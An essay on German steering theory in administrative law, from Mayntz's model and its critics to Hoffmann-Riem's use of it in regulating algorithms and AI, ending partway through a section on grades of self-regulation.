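# German steering theory in administrative law and its use in governing AI

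## What does it mean to treat administrative law as a science of steering?

Administrative law governs the dealings of citizens, companies and associations with public authorities such as the tax office, the police and the school board. For most of the twentieth century, German scholars of administrative law mainly asked whether a given act of an authority was lawful. Since the early 1990s, a group led by Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem in Hamburg and Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann in Heidelberg has also asked what effects legal rules have. Their movement is known as the New Administrative Law Science (Neue Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft). Its central concept is steering (Steuerung), which means deliberately influencing the behaviour of people or organisations toward a goal, by law or other means. Scholars who take the steering approach (Steuerungswissenschaft, literally "steering science") study how law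 produces effects as well as what it commands. The approach grew out of authorities' failure to enforce clean-air and water laws, and Hoffmann-Riem later applied it to innovation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence.

### The juristic method

The reformers set themselves apart from the juristic method (juristische Methode), the traditional way of doing administrative law in Germany. *What Is 'New' about the 'New Administrative Law Science' in Germany?* (Kahl 2010) describes this method as presupposing that law forms a coherent system and that making law is distinct from applying it. The method leaves lawmaking to politics and confines scholars to legal dogmatics (Dogmatik), the ordering and interpretation of the rules in force for their application. Its unit of study is the legal act (Rechtsakt), in Kahl's words the "formal, binding, and intervening decision of an authority", such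 as a demolition order or a tax assessment. It takes the standpoint of a citizen who wants a court to protect her from such an act.

There are good reasons for this narrowness. A demolition order affects one owner, and the judge who upholds or quashes it needs criteria that do not depend on his opinion of the housing policy. Claudio Franzius, a public lawyer sympathetic to the reform, acknowledges the older view's appeal in *Funktionen des Verwaltungsrechts im „Steuerungsparadigma“ der Neuen Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft* (functions of administrative law in the "steering paradigm" of the new science). He writes that administrative law became an autonomous discipline through the juristic method, and that the simple picture behind it still fascinates, in which the statute steers, the administration carries it out, and the courts check the administration.

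The method was also hard to abandon. Ernst Forsthoff, who wrote a leading post-war textbook, had called for a new method since 1935, at first referring explicitly to Nazi criticism of liberal legal theory. He wanted lawyers to start from what the administration does for people who depend on its services. Yet his textbook kept to the legal forms of the classic writers, above all Otto Mayer (Meinel 2007, *Ernst Forsthoff and the Intellectual History of German Administrative Law*).

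### The enforcement studies

Research from outside the law faculties finally unsettled the method. In the 1970s West Germany had new environmental statutes that were suspected of having little effect. Around the middle of the decade the federal government's expert council on the environment commissioned research into the causes, and in 1978 the sociologist Renate Mayntz and five colleagues published an empirical study of how authorities carried out the laws on air and water pollution. Mayntz summed up the lesson of this line of research in a 1987 essay, which she reprinted in *Soziale Dynamik und politische Steuerung* (social dynamics and political steering, 1997). She wrote that the steering state is a many-layered system of actors. Its lower authorities steer on their own account instead of working as neutral instruments. They sometimes do this within the discretion the law allows them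 and sometimes by breaking or bypassing the rules of procedure.

Eberhard Bohne, one of the five, followed in 1980 and 1981 with work on informal administrative action, again mostly in clean-air law. Officials and plant operators settled many matters by talking. An operator might promise to clean up by a certain date while the authority held back a formal order. This was awkward for a discipline built around the legal act, because such an understanding leaves nothing for a court to annul. The sociologist of law Hubert Treiber notes in *Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft als Steuerungswissenschaft* (2007) (the science of administrative law as a science of steering) that conventional scholars at first found this discovery especially hard to handle.

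These findings led to talk of a crisis of "regulatory law", meaning rules that work through commands, permit requirements and threats of punishment. The word "crisis" calls for some caution. Mayntz herself wrote of the "supposed" enforcement deficit that the 1978 study set out to explain, and Treiber agrees with Andreas Voßkuhle, one of the reformers, that reforms regularly draw their legitimacy from crises, real or alleged. But the core finding, that a river can stay dirty even when the statute is valid and every formal decision under it is lawful, does not depend on how deep the crisis went.

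### Mayntz's model, part by part

The reformers took their vocabulary from the 1987 essay. Mayntz explains in *Steering*, a later handbook chapter, that the word Steuerung entered German social science in the 1960s as a translation of the English "control". By the 1980s, writers were using it for almost any kind of social order, and Mayntz wanted a narrower meaning. Her five-part concept draws on everyday speech about steering a car or a ship, from which she took the idea of moving a system from one state to another.

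Steering requires a steering subject, a person or body capable of acting, such as a government, an authority or an association. The market is therefore not a steering subject, though a government can use market principles as a tool.

The steering object is whatever the steering subject tries to influence. It must be something that would keep developing on its own, such as an industry or a health system. Steering means changing the course of that development, or keeping a structure in place against pressures to change it. Building something from nothing is not steering, and neither is a one-off intervention.

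Steering also involves a goal, which is a definite change in the state of the object, and measures taken to reach it. The last part, which lawyers had thought about least, is an assumption about cause and effect. Nobody can choose a measure sensibly without some idea of how it will produce the result.

Mayntz insisted on separating the act of steering from its effect, so an attempt to steer counts as steering even if it fails. A government that raises a fuel tax to cut traffic is steering even if traffic grows. She argued that using a single word for both the act and the effect hides what she called the central problem, the "precarious" relation between the two. She later added that distinguishing the subject that steers from the object being steered draws attention to two separate matters, how capable the subject is of steering and how far the object can be steered.

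She also classified the ways regulation fails. The authorities may be unable to enforce the rule (an implementation problem), or the people it addresses may refuse to follow it (a motivation problem). If they do follow it but the original problem persists or serious side effects appear, the legislature may have misunderstood the causes (a knowledge problem), or it may have no instrument that can influence the process with any precision (a steerability problem).

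### Schuppert carries the model into law

At a conference in Hamburg in November 1991, the public lawyer Gunnar Folke Schuppert outlined how administrative law scholarship could be rebuilt as a science of steering, and in 1993 he published the argument in the movement's first volume of essays. Treiber quotes the central passage at length in the second part of his essay (2008). Schuppert gave each part of Mayntz's concept of steering a legal counterpart. The medium of steering is administrative law, so the subject can only be the elected parliament that writes it, for "the language of parliament is the statute". The object is the administration and its actions. The goals are to hold the administration to the rule of law, give its acts democratic legitimacy, and equip officials to find the relevant information and interests and balance them in a fair procedure.

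Treiber thinks the exercise yields little, since it sorts what every lawyer already knew into new categories. But the transfer did change the object of steering. In Mayntz's essay, the typical objects are parts of society such as the economy or the health service, and the authorities mostly do the steering. Schuppert treated the administration as the object. In 1994 Schmidt-Aßmann included both the administration, which parliament and the courts steer through law, and the parts of society that the administration steers in turn. Hoffmann-Riem had described the same two steps in 1990. He argued that scholars should study the conditions under which legal norms affect officials and citizens, and also those under which official measures affect the conduct of the people they address and of third parties. He summed this up as "the effecting of effects" (Bewirken von Wirkungen).

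The founders disagreed about the role empirical research should play in administrative law. In Hamburg, Schuppert wanted lawyers to base their concepts on the empirical study of administration. Schmidt-Aßmann wanted general administrative law to remain a systematic legal discipline, with empirical research correcting and supplementing it. Treiber reads Schmidt-Aßmann as having dropped his reservations about the steering concept by 1997. Whether lawyers can borrow from social science in this way at all remains disputed.

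### Means of steering beyond the statute

If administrative law is meant to produce effects, the wording of the statute is only one thing to adjust. Schuppert listed four levels for steering an administration: the rules for its decisions, its organisation and procedure, its personnel, and its finances. The reformers came to treat information as another means of steering.

Procedure determines whom an official must hear and what she must find out before she decides, and so shapes what she knows when she decides. Organisational rules about who reports to whom similarly set the premises of a decision without fixing its content. Treiber explains that lawyers had long neglected these rules because they thought a hierarchy with the power to issue instructions was enough to guarantee that officials would execute the law. His example shows how little that power may achieve. When a federal transport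 minister wanted an integrated transport programme for 1968 to 1972, he set up a group of five junior officials directly under himself, and they drafted it in secret within six months. The heads of section, who would have defended their own areas of responsibility, had no part in it.

Personnel means how many people an authority employs and what training they have. Money steers the authority through its budget, and people outside it through taxes, levies and subsidies. Information covers what the authority knows and what it tells the public in order to persuade. Mayntz gave a reason for looking beyond commands even when they are well enforced. A prohibition can stop people from doing something, but it cannot make them inventive or committed.

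The series of reform volumes, which ran from 1993 to 2004, roughly follows this list. It includes volumes on the law of administrative organisation as a "steering resource" (1997), administrative law in the information society (2000), procedure (2002) and method (2004). The handbook *Grundlagen des Verwaltungsrechts* (foundations of administrative law) then gathered the results. Hoffmann-Riem, Schmidt-Aßmann and Voßkuhle edited its three volumes, published from 2006 to 2009, and a second edition followed in 2012 and 2013. The third edition, published in 2022, has two volumes. Voßkuhle stayed on as an editor, joined by Martin Eifert and by Christoph Möllers, who had earlier criticised the steering approach. That edition has chapters on incentives, personnel and finance as well as the expected ones on formal acts and judicial control. According to Meinel, the dispute over the movement had by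 2007 outgrown the usual excitement about academic fashions, and people were comparing it to the dispute over method among constitutional lawyers in the 1920s.

Hoffmann-Riem held a chair in Hamburg from 1974 to 2008, ran the city's justice ministry from 1995 to 1997 and sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2008, according to the author's note in his *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* (law in the pull of the digital transformation). Schmidt-Aßmann taught in Heidelberg and wrote the movement's most systematic book, on general administrative law as an "ordering idea". Schuppert, who taught in Berlin, stayed closest to political science and later turned to studying governance. Voßkuhle, of Freiburg, wrote the handbook's opening chapter and was president of the Federal Constitutional Court from 2010 to 2020.

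### Structures, guarantees and levels of effect

A regulatory structure (Regelungsstruktur) is all the rules, actors, procedures and incentives that together shape behaviour in a field. Mayntz and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf coined the term in 1995, and Hoffmann-Riem uses it for the planned interplay of legal rules with organisation, personnel, procedure and money.

Some of the actors in such a structure are private. In a guarantee state (Gewährleistungsstaat), the state leaves a task to private actors but remains responsible for an acceptable result. The standard example is German telecommunications, where companies have provided the service since the privatisation of the 1990s, while the constitution obliges the federation to ensure that adequate service exists everywhere. Regulated self-regulation (regulierte Selbstregulierung) is rule-making or checking by private actors within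 a frame that the state sets and can enforce. Under the European eco-audit scheme of 1993, for example, a company sets up its own environmental management and an independent, accredited verifier examines it. The state's power to enforce the frame distinguishes regulated self-regulation from plain deregulation. Mayntz observes that the state normally keeps the right to intervene where self-government disappoints, and that the prospect of intervention pushes the parties toward agreement.

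An authority's output is the decision or rule it produces, the impact is the effect on those addressed, and the outcome is the wider effect on society. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Treiber points to a 1987 German policy analysis textbook that reserves "impact" for long-term effects.

### A factory's emissions permit

Suppose a company wants to build a furnace. Under the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, Germany's main clean-air statute, it needs a permit, and the authority must grant one if the plant will meet the statutory duties. These include causing the neighbourhood no harm and taking precautions in line with the state of the art. The authority grants the permit and sets a limit for dust, but a neighbour sues.

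A court using the juristic method asks whether the right authority acted, whether it followed the procedure, and whether the permit satisfies the statute. It also asks whether the neighbour can claim a breach of her own rights. German courts let her rely on the duty to protect the neighbourhood, but usually not on the duty of precaution, which serves the public at large. If the permit passes these tests, her suit fails and the legal analysis is complete.

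Under the steering approach, the inquiry begins at about this point. The permit is the output. The intended impact is that the company installs and runs a filter, so that less dust leaves the chimney, and the intended outcome is cleaner air and healthier lungs in the district. Three years later, someone measures the results. If dust emissions have not fallen, or have fallen without the air improving, the investigator can use Mayntz's four problems to look for the cause.

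| Problem | What it might look like here | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Two inspectors cover several hundred plants, and nobody has ever taken a reading | More staff, or a duty on the operator to measure continuously and report (personnel, information) |
| Motivation | The operator switches the filter off at night, because the electricity costs more than the likely fine | A levy on each tonne of dust (money) |
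| Knowledge | The plant keeps to its limit, but most of the district's dust comes from traffic | A study of the sources before anyone sets further limits (procedure) |
| Steerability | Companies move the dirty steps to small plants that need no permit, and do so again whenever the threshold changes | Perhaps none by command; a negotiated target for the whole industry, with a statute in reserve (regulated self-regulation) |

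Good readings must be interpreted with the same care. Dust emissions may have fallen because orders collapsed and the furnace stood idle, in which case the permit achieved nothing. To credit the permit with an effect, one has to know roughly what would have happened without it, and the rules of legal interpretation don't provide that knowledge.

The two readings can also conflict. Suppose the authority, short of inspectors, skips the formal order and makes a deal of the kind Bohne described, in which the company installs a better filter within six months and pays no fine. Dust emissions fall faster than they would have under any order, but the neighbours had no hearing and have no administrative act to challenge. Among the reformers, Franzius warns against setting the steering perspective against the normative one, for which the line between law and non-law is essential. He denies that the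 steering perspective may override the constitution's value decisions. But he adds a category between lawful and unlawful, for conduct that is legally uncertain or merely desirable or undesirable, and he wants the law to guide officials there too. In the furnace case, that could mean requiring officials to hear the neighbours before they settle anything with the company.

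## Does the steering approach work as legal scholarship?

The steering approach assumes that an authority can change what a company does, and that finding out whether it did so is part of a lawyer's job. Critics of the New Administrative Law Science have disputed both assumptions. Some doubted that the state can steer society at all. Others thought that the lawyers had misunderstood the concept of steering they borrowed, feared that the approach would weaken the authority of statutes, or pointed out that judges seemed to ignore it.

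### Whether society can be steered

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann raised the most radical doubt, which was whether law can steer other parts of society at all. In his theory, modern society consists of systems such as the economy, law and politics, each with its own basic distinction. The economy distinguishes between payment and non-payment, and law between lawful and unlawful. No system can intervene directly in another, and each processes outside events only in its own terms. In a 1988 book on the economy, which Treiber quotes, Luhmann defined steering as reducing a difference, such as the one between where a car is heading and where the driver wants it to go. In an exchange with Fritz Scharpf the following year, he argued that a system can reduce such differences only within itself. Parliament may forbid the furnace owner to exceed a limit, but in the economy the ban counts only as a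 price, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a filter costs more than that, the statute only adds an expense to the company's accounts.

Scharpf replied that governments deal with companies, associations and authorities, never with "the economy" itself. These organisations can negotiate, make commitments and understand more than one kind of reason. A company, for example, has a legal department as well as an accounts department, so it can consider the law as well as its finances. Whether a government can influence a company depends on what the company wants, who else is involved and which institutions connect them, and this has to be investigated case by case.

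Mayntz's actor-based model of steering suits lawyers better than Luhmann's systems theory. Legal duties fall on persons and organisations, and a theory that treats every success as a system's reaction to itself does little to explain why one levy cuts emissions and another does not. But the reformers did not win this argument against Luhmann themselves. Treiber observes that Mayntz's model spared them from dealing with him, because she had already rejected his theory in her 1987 essay as likely to produce a false diagnosis. Hoffmann-Riem remarked that lawyers usually find a theory of action more accessible than the abstractions of systems theory, but that is only a reason of convenience. The two camps were also closer than they looked, since Mayntz's idea that a steering object has a momentum of its own came partly out of her engagement with Luhmann. The political scientist Klaus von Beyme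 warned that such "momentum" means no more than "not steerable from outside".

In the steering model, the state sets its goals alone and carries them out through a hierarchy. Scharpf himself noted in 1994 that, when Mayntz gave the model its clear form, research she had initiated was showing how improbable such steering is, even in sectors close to the state. Luhmann was probably wrong that nobody can steer other parts of society, but he was closer to the truth about how rarely a single body at the top gets what it wants.

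Political scientists responded by replacing the word "steering" with "governance", which covers all the ways in which public and private actors regulate their common affairs, including negotiation, networks and self-regulation as well as command. Schaefer (2016), in *Die Umgestaltung des Verwaltungsrechts* (the reshaping of administrative law), traces this history from "the end of planning and steering euphoria" to a section called "from steering to network". Schuppert accepted the change and, as Treiber reports, wrote in 2006 that governance had clearly and irreversibly replaced steering in the social sciences. When authorities and companies write and carry out rules together, as they do in a guarantee state, it is hard to say who is steering whom. Voßkuhle, writing in the same handbook as Schuppert, wanted to keep the concept of steering.

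The change concedes part of Luhmann's point by giving up the idea of a single actor who steers, but it keeps the claim that rules and institutions alter what people do. It also makes responsibility harder for lawyers to assign. With Mayntz's narrower concept, an investigator knows whose goal to examine and who is answerable if the measure fails. If a committee of officials, engineers and manufacturers sets a dust limit that turns out to be useless, "governance" describes the committee well but leaves open whom the neighbours should sue. This is one point in favour of Voßkuhle's preference. The same difficulty arises under the EU's AI Act, where private standards bodies write technical rules.

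### Treiber's charge of loose borrowing

Treiber criticizes how the lawyers used social science. He begins with what a discipline concerned with norms can take from one concerned with facts. Legal scholars share a canon and a set of methods, and they adopt outside ideas only so far as they can use them. After the early meetings, mostly public lawyers attended the reform conferences. They drew mainly on one school of social science, that of Mayntz and Scharpf, and in Treiber's view they professed allegiance to it without arguing from its theory. Without meaning it as an insult, he compares them to the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's bricoleur, a handyman who strips parts from old machines because they may come in useful.

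The reformers justified the borrowing with "key concepts" (Schlüsselbegriffe), words such as "steering" that were supposed to let lawyers and social scientists exchange findings. Treiber asks how a word could do this and finds an answer in a 1997 essay by Schmidt-Aßmann, who wrote that lawyers could transfer the categories of the steering debate to familiar legal phenomena, or at least associate the two.

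Treiber regards a concept that moves between disciplines in this way as a metaphor. He draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosophers Mark Johnson and Max Black, who held that metaphors shape thought as well as decorate it. People use them to understand something abstract through something concrete, in this case administrative law through driving a car or piloting a ship. The comparison highlights some features and hides others. According to a widely held view, a metaphor can suggest hypotheses but cannot justify them. Treiber objects that the reformers never examined what kind of help the steering metaphor gave them, and so believed that methods and findings could be transferred between the two disciplines without difficulty.

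For Mayntz, the link between a measure and its result is a matter of fact that someone has to establish by research. The reformers turned this into a demand that lawyers attend to effects, and they often expressed it in words that also have a purely legal sense. The German *Folge* (consequence), for example, can mean what a norm attaches to a situation or what actually happens afterwards. The permit's legal consequence is that the company may build its furnace, while its factual consequences include whether the district's air stays clean. A writer who uses *Folge* for both can shift from the legal sense to the factual one without noticing.

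By 2006 Voßkuhle favoured a legal concept of steering. He wrote that, for lawyers, there was more to be said for understanding it as a normative context of attribution and legal consequences. Treiber reads this as an admission that the causal concept had never fitted into legal dogmatics. Without its causal content, he thinks, little is left of the concept beyond a list of questions that the public lawyer Christian Bumke drew up: who or what steers whom, by what means, in what way and to what end. The list can guide a description but explains nothing. The word "steering" then has so little content that anyone can use it to mean whatever he likes.

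The phrase "revolution on paper" comes from the historian of science I. Bernard Cohen. In Cohen's account, a scientific revolution begins in someone's head, is then written down, circulates among colleagues, and finally wins over enough of them to change how they work. If it stalls while circulating, it remains a revolution on paper. In law, practitioners decide whether to adopt what scholars propose, so Treiber adds that an invention becomes an innovation only when it guides courts or legislators. He thinks that if the movement's concepts prove hard to absorb into legal dogmatics, practitioners will probably lose interest and the revolution will stay on paper, though its proponents may still gain reputations and professorships.

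The most convincing reply comes from a debate among public law professors, recorded in *Aussprache und Schlussworte* (discussion and closing remarks), in which speakers gave up part of what the movement had claimed. Franzius said the new science was certainly a perspective but questioned whether it was a theory. Franz Reimer, whose lecture they were discussing, called it a wealth of questions, proposals about method and answers. He added that administrative lawyers still need a theory of how norms take effect. Uwe Volkmann credited the movement with opening the discipline's eyes to social change. Treiber doesn't really disagree. He grants that the concept produced an enormous number of ideas for research, and that even a poor reading of another discipline can be creative.

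The steering approach is a perspective, so it cannot be refuted as a theory can, but one can ask whether it helps with a particular problem. In *Zur kognitiven Dimension einer als Steuerungswissenschaft verstandenen Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft* (on the cognitive dimension of administrative law scholarship as a science of steering), Schuppert (2018) declares that people have written enough about the movement's academic value and sets out to demonstrate the approach's importance through environmental law. That is a sensible way to defend a perspective, but environmental law is a favourable case because the approach grew out of it. Success there would not show that the approach helps with schools or social benefits. Kahl's *What Is 'New' about the 'New Administrative Law Science' in Germany?* describes the juristic method as one-sided, but promises a "differentiated evaluation" of the alternative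 instead of simply endorsing it.

The reply works for a scholar who uses the vocabulary to find questions and then looks for evidence. Someone who asks whether the furnace owner has a motive to switch off the filter, and then checks the readings, does not need a theory of steering. But Treiber's charge holds against a scholar who concludes that a set of rules, procedures and incentives works because it is well designed, since that scholar is relying on an image instead of evidence.

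### Results and the binding force of statute

In 2017 the *Jahrbuch des öffentlichen Rechts*, a yearbook of public law, published a debate on a "provisional balance" of the movement. In *»Neue« oder »neoklassische« Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft?*, Schaefer (2017) asked whether it was "new" or "neoclassical". In *Was bleibt von der Gesetzesbindung bei der »Neuen Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft«?*, Hanschmann and Christensen (2017) asked more pointedly what the new science leaves of *Gesetzesbindung*, the principle that officials and judges must follow the statute.

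One could reasonably worry that if law faculties teach future officials to ask what works, some of them may come to treat the statute as one tool among several and set it aside when another works better. Treiber notes that an authority told to produce effects in the "best possible" way needs a usable standard of what is best. If the statute does not supply that standard, it will probably come from the official's own view of the public good.

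The steering metaphor adds to the danger because it puts the observer in the position of whoever is steering. At a symposium whose proceedings were published in 1998, the public lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl told Schuppert that Schuppert had looked at the subject from the standpoint of a state that wants to get something done. Schuppert agreed and said he had always approached steering from the side of the one who steers. The juristic method takes the opposite approach and starts from the citizen.

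The reformers can reply that holding the administration to the rule of law was one of the goals on Schuppert's list. They can also argue that German law already requires judgements about effects. Schmidt-Aßmann wrote in 2004 that the steering approach only makes clearer what the case law of the Federal Constitutional Court already contained. For example, when the court reviews an interference with a basic right, it asks whether the measure is suitable for reaching its aim, which requires some view of cause and effect.

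How far this reply succeeds depends on how much the statute has settled. If the statute requires an official to grant a permit to any operator who meets certain conditions, her opinion about the results is irrelevant, and no leading reformer has claimed otherwise. If it gives her discretion, German law requires her to use it in line with the statute's purpose, so she has to consider results to obey the law. A parliament drafting a new statute is free to consider what works, within the limits of the constitution. In these three situations, considering results is compatible with obeying the statute.

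The steering approach gives officials a good reason to make an informal deal like the one over the furnace filter, but something else has to protect the neighbours.

In the professors' debate, Christoph Engel, a lawyer who works with empirical methods, made a remark that suggests another defence. He wanted lawyers to take social problems more seriously and worried that they might become "too juristic". But he also asked whether legal scholarship influences officials by giving them a language in which to think about their office. Perhaps, he said, this was one reason why things go better in Germany than in countries where legal realism, which studies what officials and judges actually do, has been active for longer. He offered no data. If he is right, officials' belief that the statute binds them helps make the law effective, so even a scholar interested only in results would have a reason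 to protect that belief.

### Whether judges and officials use it

Rennert (2017), then president of the Federal Administrative Court, also contributed to the yearbook debate, writing about the movement and case law in *Neue Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft und Rechtsprechung*. Hüther (2023) later provided data on what judges think in *Wissenschaft und Praxis im Verwaltungsrecht (1949–2020)* (scholarship and practice in administrative law), a Heidelberg dissertation published as a book. Kahl and Schmidt-Aßmann examined the dissertation, so its findings are hard to attribute to hostility toward the movement.

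Hüther tested the thesis that scholars and practitioners of administrative law now live in "two worlds". As one sign of this, supporters of the thesis cite that the reform debate has not reached practice. Hüther surveyed administrative judges, interviewed some of them, counted citations in judgments, and traced how five legal doctrines developed.

In Hüther's survey, a broad majority of the judges reported that the reform movement's demands play no role in their daily work, and the interviews confirmed this. Yet most judges were content with legal scholarship in general. Judges at the highest level even wanted more large systematic accounts that connect special fields to the general part of administrative law, which is close to Schmidt-Aßmann's own idea of the discipline.

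The citation counts are harder to interpret. At the Federal Administrative Court, the share of citations to scholarly writing fell from about 40 per cent in the early years of the Federal Republic to about 20 per cent. Hüther does not take this as proof of a rift, because a court that cites its own earlier decisions makes its case law easier to follow. Decisions that cite no scholarly literature have also become much rarer.

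Hüther's case studies suggest that judges do take specific doctrines from scholars. In telecommunications law, scholars and courts together developed the doctrine of regulatory discretion (Regulierungsermessen), which concerns how much freedom the regulator has in making decisions. They adopted each other's terms and arguments and corrected each other. Such a doctrine helps a judge decide how closely to review a decision, whereas a general appeal to think about steering does not. He rejects the two-worlds thesis overall, but accepts that the courts have largely ignored the debates about method.

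The reformers can fairly answer this criticism, at least for the courts. They pursued the reform as an academic project, largely without practitioners. As Treiber explains, they also turned from building, police, municipal and civil service law, which dominate court practice, toward environmental, information and technology law. They did so partly to free the discipline from its fixation on court cases. An analysis of an authority's staffing is of little use to a judge deciding whether a permit is lawful. Some of the reformers' vocabulary did reach the Federal Constitutional Court, which in 1998 described certain rules on waste from industrial plants as an approving "programming" of cooperative administrative action and referred to a 1995 collection on cooperative law. But a single borrowed phrase is weak evidence that the approach changed how the court decides.

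The critics, then, are right about the courts, and they have the best data in this dispute. But Treiber's test also allows for adoption by legislators, and the approach ought to matter most to the people who draft laws and run authorities. Hüther surveyed judges, so his results don't show whether ministries and authorities have adopted it. In the professors' debate, Franzius asked his colleagues how far the approach had influenced practice, and nobody has yet answered him with comparable evidence about officials and legislators.

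## How did Hoffmann-Riem and his colleagues apply it to AI?

AI is a test of whether the steering approach is useful outside environmental law. Hoffmann-Riem came to AI through research on innovation. In *Big Data e Inteligência Artificial* (2020), an essay on how German and EU law could respond to big data, he notes that he founded a centre for law and innovation in Hamburg in 1995 and led it until 2012.

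### Innovation openness and innovation responsibility

*Innovationsverantwortung* (innovation responsibility; Eifert and Hoffmann-Riem 2009) collects essays that take a wider view of innovation than economists, who usually define it as a significant novelty that somebody hopes to profit from. The cases include nanotechnology and neural implants. In the introduction, Hoffmann-Riem and Saskia Fritzsche count as an innovation whatever people in the affected field regard as one. They use "innovation responsibility" to mean the concern that innovations should be compatible with the public interest, as a democratic process defines it. Both companies and the state bear this responsibility. The companion term is innovation openness (Innovationsoffenheit), which Hoffmann-Riem explains in his 2022 book on the digital transformation as making innovations possible, tolerating them and, where necessary,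 stimulating them.

Commands and prohibitions serve these aims badly because they stay much as the legislature wrote them while the things they regulate keep changing. Hoffmann-Riem and Fritzsche point out that law should give people certainty about what to expect, whereas innovation proceeds in loops and jumps, especially in the early phases between an invention and its arrival on the market.

By 2022 Hoffmann-Riem thought AI had sharpened the conflict between encouraging innovation and avoiding its risks, because AI develops so fast and its social effects are so hard to foresee. He recommends assessing consequences before and after a technology comes into use, and keeping innovations reversible as far as possible. He does not say which aim should take priority when they conflict, and his definition of responsibility covers both, since it includes securing desirable innovations. Reversibility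 is the most practical of his suggestions, but his own account of platform markets shows how hard it is to achieve. A network becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so it is easiest to change while it is small, when people know least about its effects.

Younger scholars took up the subject with Hoffmann-Riem. Wischmeyer and Rademacher edited *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a collection of sixteen chapters, on the premise that AI concerns all lawyers and is not a specialised sub-discipline. Hoffmann-Riem's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Law and Regulation" (pp. 1–29), opens the volume. The second of the book's two parts is called "Governance of and Through Artificial Intelligence", and the distinction between governing AI and governing through it is also central to his own work. He set out his views at greater length in his 2022 book, which draws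 on his earlier publications.

### A legal rule and a rule in software

Hoffmann-Riem argued in *Controle do Comportamento por Meio de Algoritmos* (2019) that digital algorithms are technical rules that increasingly compete with law as a means of steering behaviour. He compares the two kinds of rule in detail in the 2022 book.

Many legal rules leave room for interpretation. Under German police law, the more important the threatened interest, the less likely the harm has to be before the police may intervene. An officer who applies this formula must judge for herself how grave and how probable the danger is. Other rules set a goal and leave the means open, or depend on whether a judge is personally convinced that something happened. People who interpret such rules draw on experience, earlier decisions and their organisation's habits, and consider whether their decision might be appealed.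 Hoffmann-Riem concludes that the law often sets only a corridor of defensible decisions, within which a decision could have gone the other way without being wrong or arbitrary. He applies the steering approach here because personnel, organisation, procedure and resources influence which decision within the corridor an official makes.

A conventional computer program needs unambiguous symbols and steps fixed in advance. To put the police formula into software, a programmer would have to assign numbers to gravity and probability and set the threshold. These choices involve value judgements, as the officer's do, but the programmer makes them once, away from any particular case, and they apply to everyone. Hoffmann-Riem sees an advantage in this, since the hidden motives of individual officials no longer influence decisions. But if the software contains a criterion that discriminates against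 women, it will affect every case.

How much this matters depends on how much a person still decides. Hoffmann-Riem adopts three terms from the German government's Data Ethics Commission. In an algorithm-based decision, an official uses computed information but decides for herself. In an algorithm-driven decision, the computed result narrows her choice in practice. In an algorithm-determined decision, she has no influence. He sees a considerable risk that officials will stop checking algorithm-driven decisions even where they are still free to depart from the result.

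Part of the comparison is out of date. Hoffmann-Riem finished the book in November 2021 and wrote that software agents were so far incapable of using tacit knowledge, intuition or empathy. Language models can now read a statute and argue about what an open phrase means in a particular case, without anyone first translating it into fixed steps. He allowed for something like this in a footnote, where he wrote that even if computers learned to interpret meaning, the result would differ in quality from interpretation by people who deal with one another. This objection is better because it concerns who should decide and does not depend on the state of the technology.

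### Governance of algorithms and by algorithms

In 1999 the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* that the internet's hardware and software form an architecture that shapes what people do. Hoffmann-Riem sees a parallel between this architecture and the regulatory structure. Both ideas shift attention to the people who write programs, build networks, devise business models and use the services, and away from the single rule or algorithm.

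Hoffmann-Riem uses the term "governance by algorithms" for the use of algorithmic systems to solve problems, settle disputes or steer behaviour. A video platform does this when its software chooses what a teenager sees next. He counts it as a new mode of governance alongside markets, hierarchies, negotiation, networks and contracts. "Governance of algorithms" concerns how the systems are created and what makes them good enough to use. A law requiring the platform to test its software is an example.

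Hoffmann-Riem proposes two tests for governance by algorithms. The first is whether the decision is at least as good as one reached in the traditional way. The second is whether something else can do the job of any safeguard the system removes. For instance, an authority that automates its decisions would need some equivalent of the conversation in which a citizen explains why her case is unusual.

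The distinction extends Hoffmann-Riem's older formula, "the effecting of effects". But the body between parliament and society is now often a private company rather than a public authority. Parliament cannot staff the company, fund it or give it instructions, and it already steers its users for its own purposes.

### Why algorithmic systems are hard for law to reach

Inspectors cannot see data and algorithms as they can see a chimney, so it takes technical effort to follow what a company does with them. Default settings can reflect values and interests that go unnoticed. Designers also use "dark patterns", such as a preselected option, to push people toward a purchase without their noticing. Systems become more opaque as more companies contribute to them. After a failure, it may be unclear whether the hardware, software, service or input data caused it, and therefore who is liable. In Mayntz's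 terms, this is an implementation problem, because an authority cannot enforce a rule if it cannot tell who broke it. Hoffmann-Riem adds that digital techniques can make some processes easier to observe.

Law is also hard to implement when companies operate across borders. It mostly applies only within a state's territory, and Hoffmann-Riem describes companies that choose their seat in a state with weak regulation, naming Ireland for data protection. To address this, EU data protection law covers business in the European market even when the computers are elsewhere, and he wants to extend this principle to other fields. Such rules can still be hard to enforce, and he cites Saxony's data protection commissioner, who reported for 2019 that his office had difficulty acting against companies based only outside the EU.

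Open-ended development leaves the legislature with a knowledge problem, since it has to write rules for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

The last difficulty Hoffmann-Riem raises is that lawyers usually assign responsibility by asking what caused what, while algorithmic systems work with correlations. In credit scoring, a lender may treat an applicant as a bad risk because she belongs to a group whose members often default, without having established anything about her. He does not want to ban such reasoning. Courts and officials also decide under uncertainty, using experience, probabilities and rules on the burden of proof, and a system that processes more information may predict better than they do. But a prediction that is accurate across a group does not give the rejected applicant a reason that concerns her. His broader claim that algorithmic systems cannot grasp causal connections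 no longer holds, because current models can form causal hypotheses and run code to test them.

### Grades of self-regulation

If authorities know so little and companies know so much, it is tempting to let the companies make the rules. Hoffmann-Riem distinguishes five arrangements, which differ in how far the state is involved:

- Private actors arrange their own affairs.
- Groups in society regulate themselves, as an industry might through a common code.
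- Public and private rule-making mix in a hybrid form.
- Companies make commitments in order to avoid state sanctions.
- The state sets the frame for private rule-making, which is regulated self-regulation.

He thinks that rules made by the companies themselves currently dominate the internet, and he calls the platforms "private legislators".

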